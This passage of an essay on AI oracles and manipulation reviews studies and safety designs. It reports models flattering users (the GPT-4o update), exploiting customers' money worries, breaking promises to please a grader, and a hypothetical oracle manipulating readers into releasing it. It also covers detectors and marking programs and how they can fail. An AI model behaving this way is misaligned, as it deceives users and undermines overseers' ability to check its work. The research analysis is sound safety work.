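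Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general chatbot preferences, this time using full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they went back to incomplete stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, but they found that the code for the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

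The original paper's first author defended limiting the information, pointing out that human judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids that the scoring models lacked.

The judges still accepted more wrong answers, but the critique changes the likely explanation. The story model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and its reward couldn't distinguish right from wrong, so it could improve mainly by becoming more persuasive. Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this explanation, since models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less. Their study is therefore good evidence that models can learn to sound right when nobody in the training process can check the facts, but poor evidence that standard training teaches them to do so when the facts are available.

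The study does not show deliberate deception. The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on their own model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

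OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so OpenAI couldn't attribute the whole effect to the ratings.

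The company's checks before launch had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reactions. User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason for the release.

This is the best real-world evidence that rewarding users' approval can teach a model to please them at their expense. It shows that the model had an incentive to flatter and very probably learned the habit, but OpenAI published nothing to suggest that the model planned its flattery. The company recognised the problem within days, partly because the flattery was so widespread. If the model had flattered only 2% of its users, the problem might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

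### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

A company might also reward human reactions other than ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message.

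The simpler training method taught a model to imitate the winning messages. The other method also taught it to predict what audience members thought of each message. Choosing one message out of two applies only one bit of selection, much less than in the thumbs-up experiments. An AI judge then measured how often the messages contained harmful content.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after, by method | Llama before | Llama after, by method |
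| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

El and Zou report that training raised Qwen's social media disinformation by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in most cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing less disinformation.

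Other results also showed only a weak link between misrepresentation and success. The simpler training method raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by more than half, but the trained model's sales pitches beat the original's at a rate only 0.08 percentage points above an even split. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods for Llama. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

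El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the skill it had learned from simulated buyers carried over to humans. El and Zou didn't test whether false claims caused the preference. Their study shows that the models had an incentive to win over the audience and that they drifted modestly towards harmful content as they learned. Some of that drift may be a side effect of training, rather than something that helped the models persuade people.

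### Giving an assistant an outcome to reach

Two studies from 2026 told trained models what outcome to achieve, instead of training them to achieve it. Such studies can show whether a model already has the skills to manipulate people and will use them when someone else supplies the goal, but they can't show that optimisation teaches manipulation.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 conversations about personal problems, purchases, politics, career choices and unclear rules. GPT-4o played the user, and an AI judge scored 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10. The researchers then gave two of the models extra instructions, such as to steer the user towards a particular choice or to make the user more dependent.

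With these instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2's average score rose by 0.70 for encouraging dependency and by 0.36 for emotional blackmail, and the simulated user resisted less. When the researchers told the model to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the same scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. The instructions barely affected how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4. This null result is important because GPT-5.4 was among the most capable models tested.

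The scores should be read with caution. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective raised its scores for several other tactics, including "tactical deception". Yue and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been scoring cautious wording. The judge also read the models' private reasoning, which could reveal plans, but a model's reasoning about a goal it has just been given doesn't show that it formed the goal itself.

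Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, used a more controlled design to study shopping and service assistants. They gave 15 models everyday decisions with two options and asked each model 20 times which it recommended. When a model clearly preferred one option, they told it that the business wanted the customer to choose the other. In one case, an airline passenger could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time until its instructions told it to promote the voucher.

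Customers also revealed something about themselves. Some wrote that money was extremely tight, while otherwise identical customers wrote that it was no issue. Others felt anxious or calm, knew little or a lot about the subject, and had nobody or somebody to talk to. The researchers counted how often a reply used this disclosure as a reason to take the business's option or as pressure to decide. They defined the targeting effect as

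(rise with vulnerable customers) − (rise with matched customers),

where each rise compares replies with the business goal to replies without it. To take invented numbers, suppose the goal raises exploitation from 2% to 20% for anxious customers and from 2% to 13% for calm ones. The rises are 18 and 11 points, so the targeting effect is 7 points. The subtraction removes any general increase in pushiness.

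Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the business's option, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money worries to do it. The nine open models pushed this option in 14% of replies when they had no goal and 54% when they had one. The targeting effect was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. It grew to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instructions promised the assistant points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. Customers who knew little about the subject were slightly less likely than knowledgeable ones to receive exploitative replies, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

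The newest Gemini model had the strongest effect for money worries, at 21.6 points. OpenAI's recent models behaved very differently. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies when told to, but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money, and advised one of them against paying for the seat selection it had been told to sell. A capable model can therefore detect a customer's weakness without exploiting it.

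Jiang and colleagues also trained programs to detect exploitation. The programs were correct about 79% of the time when given only the assistant's reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose AI judges averaged at most 62%. When the business told the assistant to hide its goal, the programs could still detect exploitation but had great difficulty determining whether the business had caused it.

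The business gave these assistants their goal and, in the stronger instructions, even asked them to reason about the customer's fears. The study is therefore evidence that many models can plan a manipulative reply when asked, but not that they had learned to pursue the sale as a goal of their own. It also measured only the text of single replies to artificial customers, not how customers responded.

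### Learning to please the grader

The best evidence that training can produce something closer to planning concerns the grader, the process (here usually automated) that scores a model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model does what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

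To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other learned the reverse. They used training because models can recognise a prompt that states these preferences as a test. When the researchers did try such prompts, GPT-5.5 noticed the test and sided with the user.

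They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

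Across 14 programming tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on trivial matters, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The models had not become more obedient to everyone, because preferences that the documents attributed to users or developers gained little or no influence when the grader wasn't involved.

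The two copies of the late version behaved differently depending on what they believed earned a reward, whereas a fixed habit would have produced similar behaviour in both. The test of intent described earlier is meant to detect this kind of adaptation. The late version also often stated the choice openly in its written reasoning. This is good evidence of planning for the grader's approval, at least in programming tasks, though the models were breaking promises rather than manipulating a reader's beliefs.

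Later safety training might weaken the tendency, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may consider the grader in programming tasks but rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation. They also found that teaching another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average influence of the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. If an oracle with the same tendency believed that its users' ratings determined its score, it could begin to flatter them without further training.

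## How far conversation with an AI moves people

Language models simulated most of the users in those experiments. The argument about optimising oracles also depends on how far a written answer can change what real people believe and do. Researchers have measured this in trials with tens of thousands of participants.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, AI systems in experiments were often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views. Evidence from ordinary life was limited at the time, and some theoretical work and simulations suggested that the cost of reaching people and the difficulty of persuading them would limit the impact. Later trials have included expert human persuaders, real donations and follow-ups up to ten months later.

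### Google DeepMind's test in three domains

Most trials measure persuasion of any kind, but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation specifically in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Working mainly at Google DeepMind, they recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and recorded how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people changed.

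Each participant first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. In half of these conversations, the instructions also told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the other half, they gave it the goal without the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

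Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. They learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. The table gives the share of people starting on the other side who switched, and the share of all participants who committed money.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI given a goal | AI told to manipulate |
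| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversation had the largest effect in finance, where it more than tripled the odds of switching. On public policy, it changed opinions and raised petition signing from 34% to about 40%, but the small rise in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the model that had only a goal was no better than the cards at making people switch and worse at strengthening a preference they already had.

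Some of the variation between domains probably comes from the set-up. The health cards looked like customer reviews and moved people more than the cards in the other domains did. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training. Results varied by location too, with participants in India differing from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The cards were also one-sided, so the figures measure only what conversation adds to one-sided reading.

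Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the public policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to fear. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Although replies with cues were more than three times as common in the first group, the two groups of participants did not differ significantly on any persuasion outcome in that domain.

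Some kinds of cue were associated with more belief change and others, including appeals to fear and guilt, with less. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because a model may use them when someone is already resisting. The counts are also rough. The checking model matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

A count of manipulative phrases is therefore a poor measure of how much a system influences people. Training an oracle to avoid such phrases would make it more respectful of its users, but it might influence them just as much.

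### Belief change under a hidden incentive

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied everyday advice, which is closer to how people would use an oracle. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In four of the six groups, the model had a hidden incentive, which was harmful in two groups (for example, getting the user to spend more) and beneficial in two. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

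Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction, but the median change was close to zero and the average net change was only about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly three points. Many people barely moved, while others moved a long way in opposite directions. Both averages combine groups that the model pushed in different directions with groups it did not push at all, so neither measures the effect of a hidden incentive. The clearest sign of such an effect is that a harmful incentive doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief.

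Shen and colleagues then applied several published methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated reliably with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was just 0.14. This agrees with the DeepMind result, although Shen and colleagues compared whole conversations instead of groups with different instructions.

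Premise 4 requires a system to model its user well enough to find answers that work. Shen and colleagues tested something similar by giving four language models the transcript and the participant's first rating, and asking them to predict the second. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the models could partly predict who would move and in which direction. They were much worse at predicting how far. The best model was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for assuming that nobody would change. Adding a profile of the participant's personality, values and background clearly helped only one of the four models.

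These models could read the whole conversation before making a prediction. An oracle would have to predict the user's reaction while still choosing its words, which is harder. But even rough predictions can be enough to manipulate someone.

### Warning people during the conversation

If people change their minds because they don't notice the influence, warning them should help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this with 488 people who asked for advice from a model pursuing a harmful hidden objective. After the model's third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Their interface then labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words on request and explained what hidden aim they might serve.

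Beliefs shifted towards the model's objective by an average of 15.3 points without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. The difference between the groups was half a standard deviation. People who received no warnings gave the model an average of 5.0 out of 7 for good intentions, although it was steering them towards something harmful. Those who received warnings gave it 3.5.

The effect is large, but several features of the trial favoured it. The researchers used statements that had produced the biggest shifts in the study by Shen and colleagues, and offered each participant the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest. They measured beliefs once, right after the conversation. Nobody in the trial talked to an honest assistant, so we can't tell from the result whether the warnings would also make people resist good advice.

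Warned participants still went along with the model in about 40% of their messages. When they pushed back, they were about six times as likely to dispute its claims as to question its motives.

The interface also displayed a plan that an ordinary user's software would not have, in which the model wrote down before each reply which tactic and which hidden incentive it would use. When the researchers asked a separate language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human labels was little better than chance. The two human labellers agreed with each other only moderately.

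### Information, accuracy and political opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiment, in which they selected chatbot replies for their effect on opinion, was part of a larger project. Across the project, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, a persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

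The models seemed to persuade people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to supply information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average and never more than one.

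About 81% of the claims were accurate, but telling models to supply more information made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

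If the falsehoods were merely a by-product of persuasion, that is only partly reassuring. An oracle scored on changing people's opinions would gain nothing from a claim being false, but it would gain from making more claims than it could support, and its score would not fall when some of them were wrong.

Readers don't seem to catch inaccurate claims themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05.

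### Expert persuaders and real actions

That later project compared AI with skilled humans in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

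Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. AI systems moved them by about 13 or 14 points. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. When 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, they improved by only one point, which could be due to chance.

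The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The lead apparently came from how much material the AI could produce, and there was no sign that it understood the listener more deeply.

In the last study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

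In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 participants, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

How much a version of the chatbot changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, though with so few conditions the experiments could have missed a moderate link. Still, supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight approaches for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people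 who had not supported the cause, and mostly got signatures from people who already had.

### The dispute over effect sizes

Sceptics can accept all these figures and still think the danger modest. Researchers paid participants for their attention, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot. The actions required little of participants. Much of the persuasion came from mostly accurate information, and people who change their minds because of accurate information aren't being manipulated.

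The effects also fade. In the 2025 project, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with expert humans, the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

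Some of these limits are weaker for an oracle. Its users start the conversation, so it doesn't have to get their attention. They may ask about things they can't judge, as in the DeepMind finance task, where the funds were new to participants and the effects were largest. A belief that fades within months can still affect an irreversible decision made the same afternoon. If the oracle's score is a rating given a minute after the answer, later fading doesn't reduce the incentive to manipulate.

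Repeated conversations could keep an effect going. Suppose that each monthly conversation adds 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The shift just after a conversation would then rise towards

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points,

and would fall to about 6.7 before the next one. This assumes that the effects simply add up, which nobody has tested over months. People might get tired of the same arguments, or come to trust a familiar adviser more.

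The small benefit from personal data is also hard to extrapolate. The 2025 project gave models a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and at most nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with a year of someone's private conversations would know much more. All the persuaders in these trials were also strangers to the people they talked to, and messages from someone the recipient knows can be unusually effective.

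The petition and donation results make it likely that AI can change what people do as well as the beliefs they state. There are stronger grounds for doubting that it can get people to make large sacrifices, or that its effects last. No trial has shown a conversation moving people to make a large sacrifice against their interests, and ethical rules would rightly prevent researchers from trying to produce that result. On the present evidence, a single conversation usually moves people a little, sometimes moves them a lot, and has only a small effect after several months. This is much less than control over a person, which premise 3 doesn't require.

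### What this implies about a far more capable system

A more capable system could send any message that a weaker one could, so with the same access to people it could influence them at least as much as the systems in these trials did. The trials don't show whether it would use that ability.

An upper bound is much harder to find. In the 2025 project, each tenfold increase in a model's training computation added about 1.6 points of persuasion. If that trend continued, a hundredfold increase would add only about 3.2 points. But among the commercial models alone, the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and differences in training mattered more than size. The trend across present models also can't predict what would happen if a system found a different way to influence people.

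Comparisons between humans give a little more reason to expect limits. Elite debaters were less than twice as persuasive as ordinary people, despite years of practice, and individual persuaders within each group differed very little. Perhaps most people's political opinions can't move much further in one conversation, however good the argument, although the AI did move them further simply by supplying more material. The trials could not test a persuader that understands its listener far better than any human could, because none was available.

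The results on detection are easier to extend to a system that knows much more about the subject than the reader does. People already fail to notice which claims are false, and automated detectors struggle to identify manipulation from text. Both tasks should be harder with such a system. The successful warning interface avoided the problem by displaying a plan that its designers had told the model to write. A system that had learned during training to influence people might have no such plan to display.

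## Rewarding only unread answers, and limiting answers to a short list

The trials of persuasion can't say how easily a far more capable system could move its user. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid the question by assuming the worst. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers earns the highest reward through its effect on the reader. They call this answer e and treat it as one more entry in a list:

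o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e.

The model includes nothing about what e contains or why it works. In the paper, e leads people to release the oracle from confinement, but the argument would be the same for any other effect that gave the oracle as high a reward. An oracle that gives the top-scoring answer gives e. A design that is safe with such an oracle should also be safe with weaker systems.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two such designs. Their counterfactual oracle could still give e, but doing so would not raise its score, because the score no longer depends on the user's reaction. This makes premise 2 false. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't give e, because it has to choose from a short list of permitted answers. That design targets premise 3, the existence of answers that raise the score by changing the user.

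### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Suppose an investor asks what profit a company will make next year. Call the true figure F and the oracle's answer o. Once the counterfactual oracle has answered, a random draw decides what happens:

- With a small probability there is an erasure event, E. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the company's results and gives the oracle a score S(F, o) for accuracy.
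- Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the investor read the answer.

Let I_E be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The reward is then

R = I_E × S(F, o).

Writing E(…) with brackets for an expected value, the expected reward is

P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E),

the chance of an erasure times the expected score when one occurs. The chance of an erasure is the same for every answer, so only the second factor affects the choice. If the score is the squared error with a minus sign, that factor equals

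−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)².

The variance measures how unpredictable the profit is when nobody reads the forecast. In the bank-run example, the oracle gained by making events more predictable. Here it can't, because an answer that nobody reads has no effect on the profit. The oracle can only reduce the last term, which is zero when o = E(F | E), the expected profit if nobody reads the forecast. Other proper scoring rules for averages give the same result.

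For the same reason, the Oracle no longer benefits from giving the answer e. That answer works only if someone reads it, and then the reward is zero. If it is erased unread, it is rewarded only for its accuracy as a forecast, and it is inaccurate. This is true whether erasures happen half the time or once in a thousand answers.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the draw as a coin toss that cuts one of two causal arrows. It cuts the arrow from the answer to the reward when people read the answer, and the arrow from the answer to the state of the world when the answer can earn a reward. No complete path ever runs from the answer, through its reader, to the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) likewise concludes that the incentive to influence the actual world disappears.

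One erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together. The oracle can also be made to name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability o, by rewarding it with 2o − o² if that outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. An honest report of probability q earns q² on average, so naming an outcome with a 60% chance earns an average of 0.36, while naming one with a 30% chance earns only 0.09. The quadratic rule from the bank example would not work here, because the average reward for correctly giving an outcome a 1% chance is 0.98, so the oracle would name something that almost certainly won't happen.

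### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the counterfactual design on 26 fictional companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people see it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a very simple neural network that received only the company's identity and learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it.

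Take the company whose undisturbed profit is 6. If the oracle predicts 6 and investors read the prediction, the actual profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

A self-confirming prediction p satisfies p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to find that number, because its reward depends only on the undisturbed profit.

As training went on, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. More training couldn't have removed that error. By the formula, every profitable company would still earn 30% more than a perfectly trained network had forecast.

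A user who knew the formula could multiply each forecast by 1.3. But if investors then responded to the corrected figure of 7.8 instead of 6, the profit would rise again, to 8.88.

The experiment shows what a simple learner learns from the reward. It doesn't test whether a capable oracle would refrain from manipulating its readers, because this network had no model of investors and could produce only a number.

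### A forecast for a world the user is not in

Heitzig objects that the answer assumes no one will read it, which the user knows is false even when asking. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast no longer applies once it is read. In his example, a startup founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle stays silent, so a counterfactual oracle would tell her 40%. But once she and her investors have read that, her chance is about 31%.

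Armstrong acknowledged this drawback. In *Contest*, his 2019 invitation to suggest good questions for either design, he wrote that a counterfactual answer might not mean anything real to its users, because it concerns a world they don't live in.

The error is largest for a trusted oracle that many people consult, which could also do the most harm if it chose its forecasts for their effects. Suppose a run on the bank is 40% likely when the newspaper prints no forecast. A counterfactual oracle announces 40%, and the actual chance becomes 35.5%. The oracle that maximised its score on published forecasts announced 100% and made a run about 95% likely. An error of 4.5 points seems well worth accepting to avoid that.

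When people want a warning, the most useful forecast is often of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If a town asks how many houses the river will flood this winter, "300 if you do nothing" is more useful than a figure that already allows for the sandbags people will put out after hearing it.

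The drawback is harder to accept for the founder, who wants to know what will happen after her investors have read the answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, suggest a compromise in which the oracle assumes that people read a simpler program's forecast instead of its own. If the simpler program said 40%, the oracle would tell the founder 31%. Once her investors read that, her chance would fall to about 23%, so the answer would still be wrong, by eight points instead of nine.

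More recent designs try to predict the effects of an answer instead of hiding it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, cite the counterfactual oracle as a source for their approach, but they would estimate how likely an event is if the system were to output q, for many different values of q. The founder could then see how each possible forecast would affect her chances. The paper describes making such estimates accurate as an open problem. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also have their system model the effects of releasing a prediction. With erasures, by contrast, the actual outcome provides the correct answer for the case the oracle is predicting.

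### Which questions a machine can mark

People can't rate answers they don't read, so every question needs an automated way of checking the answer, as Armstrong reminded people who entered his contest. That requirement rules out the star ratings that led the café owner's oracle to flatter her, but also most requests for advice.

The café owner could ask how much money a second branch would make in its first year. The oracle has a reason to answer this well only if she opens the branch when the forecast is erased before she sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine. An oracle asked whether a treatment will work gives a useful answer only if doctors test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. Few people would agree to this for decisions that are expensive or dangerous to make blindly.

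In *Contest*, Armstrong suggested a way to ask which of a million research projects deserves funding. The funder asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. If an erasure occurs, the funder picks two teams at random, supports both for a year and compares the results. This gives the oracle the right incentive, but it might be almost useless for training. If the oracle earns a score only when the funder picks the team it named, it will earn one in about 1 of every 500,000 erasures.

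Contest entrants suggested better uses for the counterfactual oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions had it predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. For example, it could predict the most popular posts on a research forum during some future period, and a program could score the prediction by its similarity to the posts people actually wrote. Such a forecast loses little by describing a world where nobody read it, because the research is useful either way.

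One objection to an entrant's suggestion was that another AI might have written some of the posts to manipulate their readers. An oracle that predicted those posts accurately would pass the manipulation on. Erasures remove the oracle's own reason to manipulate its user, but they don't keep manipulation by others out of its predictions. The entrant replied that the oracle could predict posts on a private forum within a trusted research team, which would reduce this risk but leave less work to predict.

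The marking program is another weak point. In the forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one critic asked how anyone could build a marking system that a superintelligence couldn't exploit, especially when people may not look at the answers. Another participant replied that the program can be very simple. For a profit forecast, it only has to subtract one number from another. For the forum posts, it would need something like a language model to judge similarity, and the entrant conceded that the oracle might find text that fooled the model. So the protection weakens as the questions become more open-ended.

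### Making the erasures real and frequent enough

The oracle must not be able to predict which answers will be erased. If it could, it might forecast carefully in those cases and write anything in the others, where its reward is zero regardless. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, proposes a similar method, with developers waiting until the system has dealt with a case before deciding whether to train on it. As long as the choice is random and the system can't foresee it, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the rest.

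The oracle must not be able to influence the draw either. It would gain from making erasures more common if its accuracy scores are usually positive, and rarer if they are usually negative, as with negative squared error.

Rare erasures make learning slow. If 1% of answers are erased, developers need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 marked answers, and about 1,000 users get no answer. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* also points out that giving every published answer a reward of zero could confuse a learning algorithm, because good and bad answers then look equally successful. It suggests leaving published answers out of training. Developers could also do most of the training beforehand and use erasures mainly to keep the oracle up to date.

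*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version where the erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. Users then always get their answers, but the forecasts depend on how well that model predicts a situation that never occurs.

Even a real erasure can fail if the user asks again. Suppose an investor's answer is erased and the investor puts the same question to a second oracle. The investor will probably read the second answer and act on it, so the first oracle's most accurate forecast has to account for the effects of that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would obey, since they could easily rephrase the question or split it up.

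A reader of Armstrong's announcement, *Oracle paper*, asked why the oracle couldn't assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that if one erasure has probability ε, then n erasures in a row have probability εⁿ, and a user who had lost every answer would probably behave strangely. With ε at 1%, three erasures in a row have a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Forecasts based on such a rare event would tell users even less about their own situation.

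The same difficulty arises if two organisations each run a counterfactual oracle. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind both asking about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where people can't read its own forecast but can read the other one. The 26-company formula shows what may follow. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two forecasts for the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, and suppose investors respond to whichever forecast they can see. Ignoring the rare cases where both are erased, accurate forecasts must satisfy

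p₁ = 4.2 + 0.6p₂ and p₂ = 4.2 + 0.6p₁.

The only solution is for both to predict 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that neither oracle would have reached by itself. Users get this forecast even though neither oracle has gained by steering investors. In a case like the bank run, with several self-confirming forecasts, the two oracles could settle on a harmful one. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that the organisations could avoid this by using the same random draw, so that all the erasures happen together. Competitors would have to cooperate to do this.

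The post disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion that their designs are safe, arguing that training may produce a system that pursues something other than the reward its developers defined. Commenters on the post worried about a system that pursues a good recorded score by any means and behaves well only until it can tamper with the marking program. In the reply *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, a commenter adds that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling answers exist, even if it had never encountered one in training. These criticisms are sound, because the proof that influencing readers earns no reward applies to a trained oracle only if the oracle has learned to pursue only that reward.

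### A short list of permitted answers

The low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a fixed list, L, that does not contain e. People can inspect every entry, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no".

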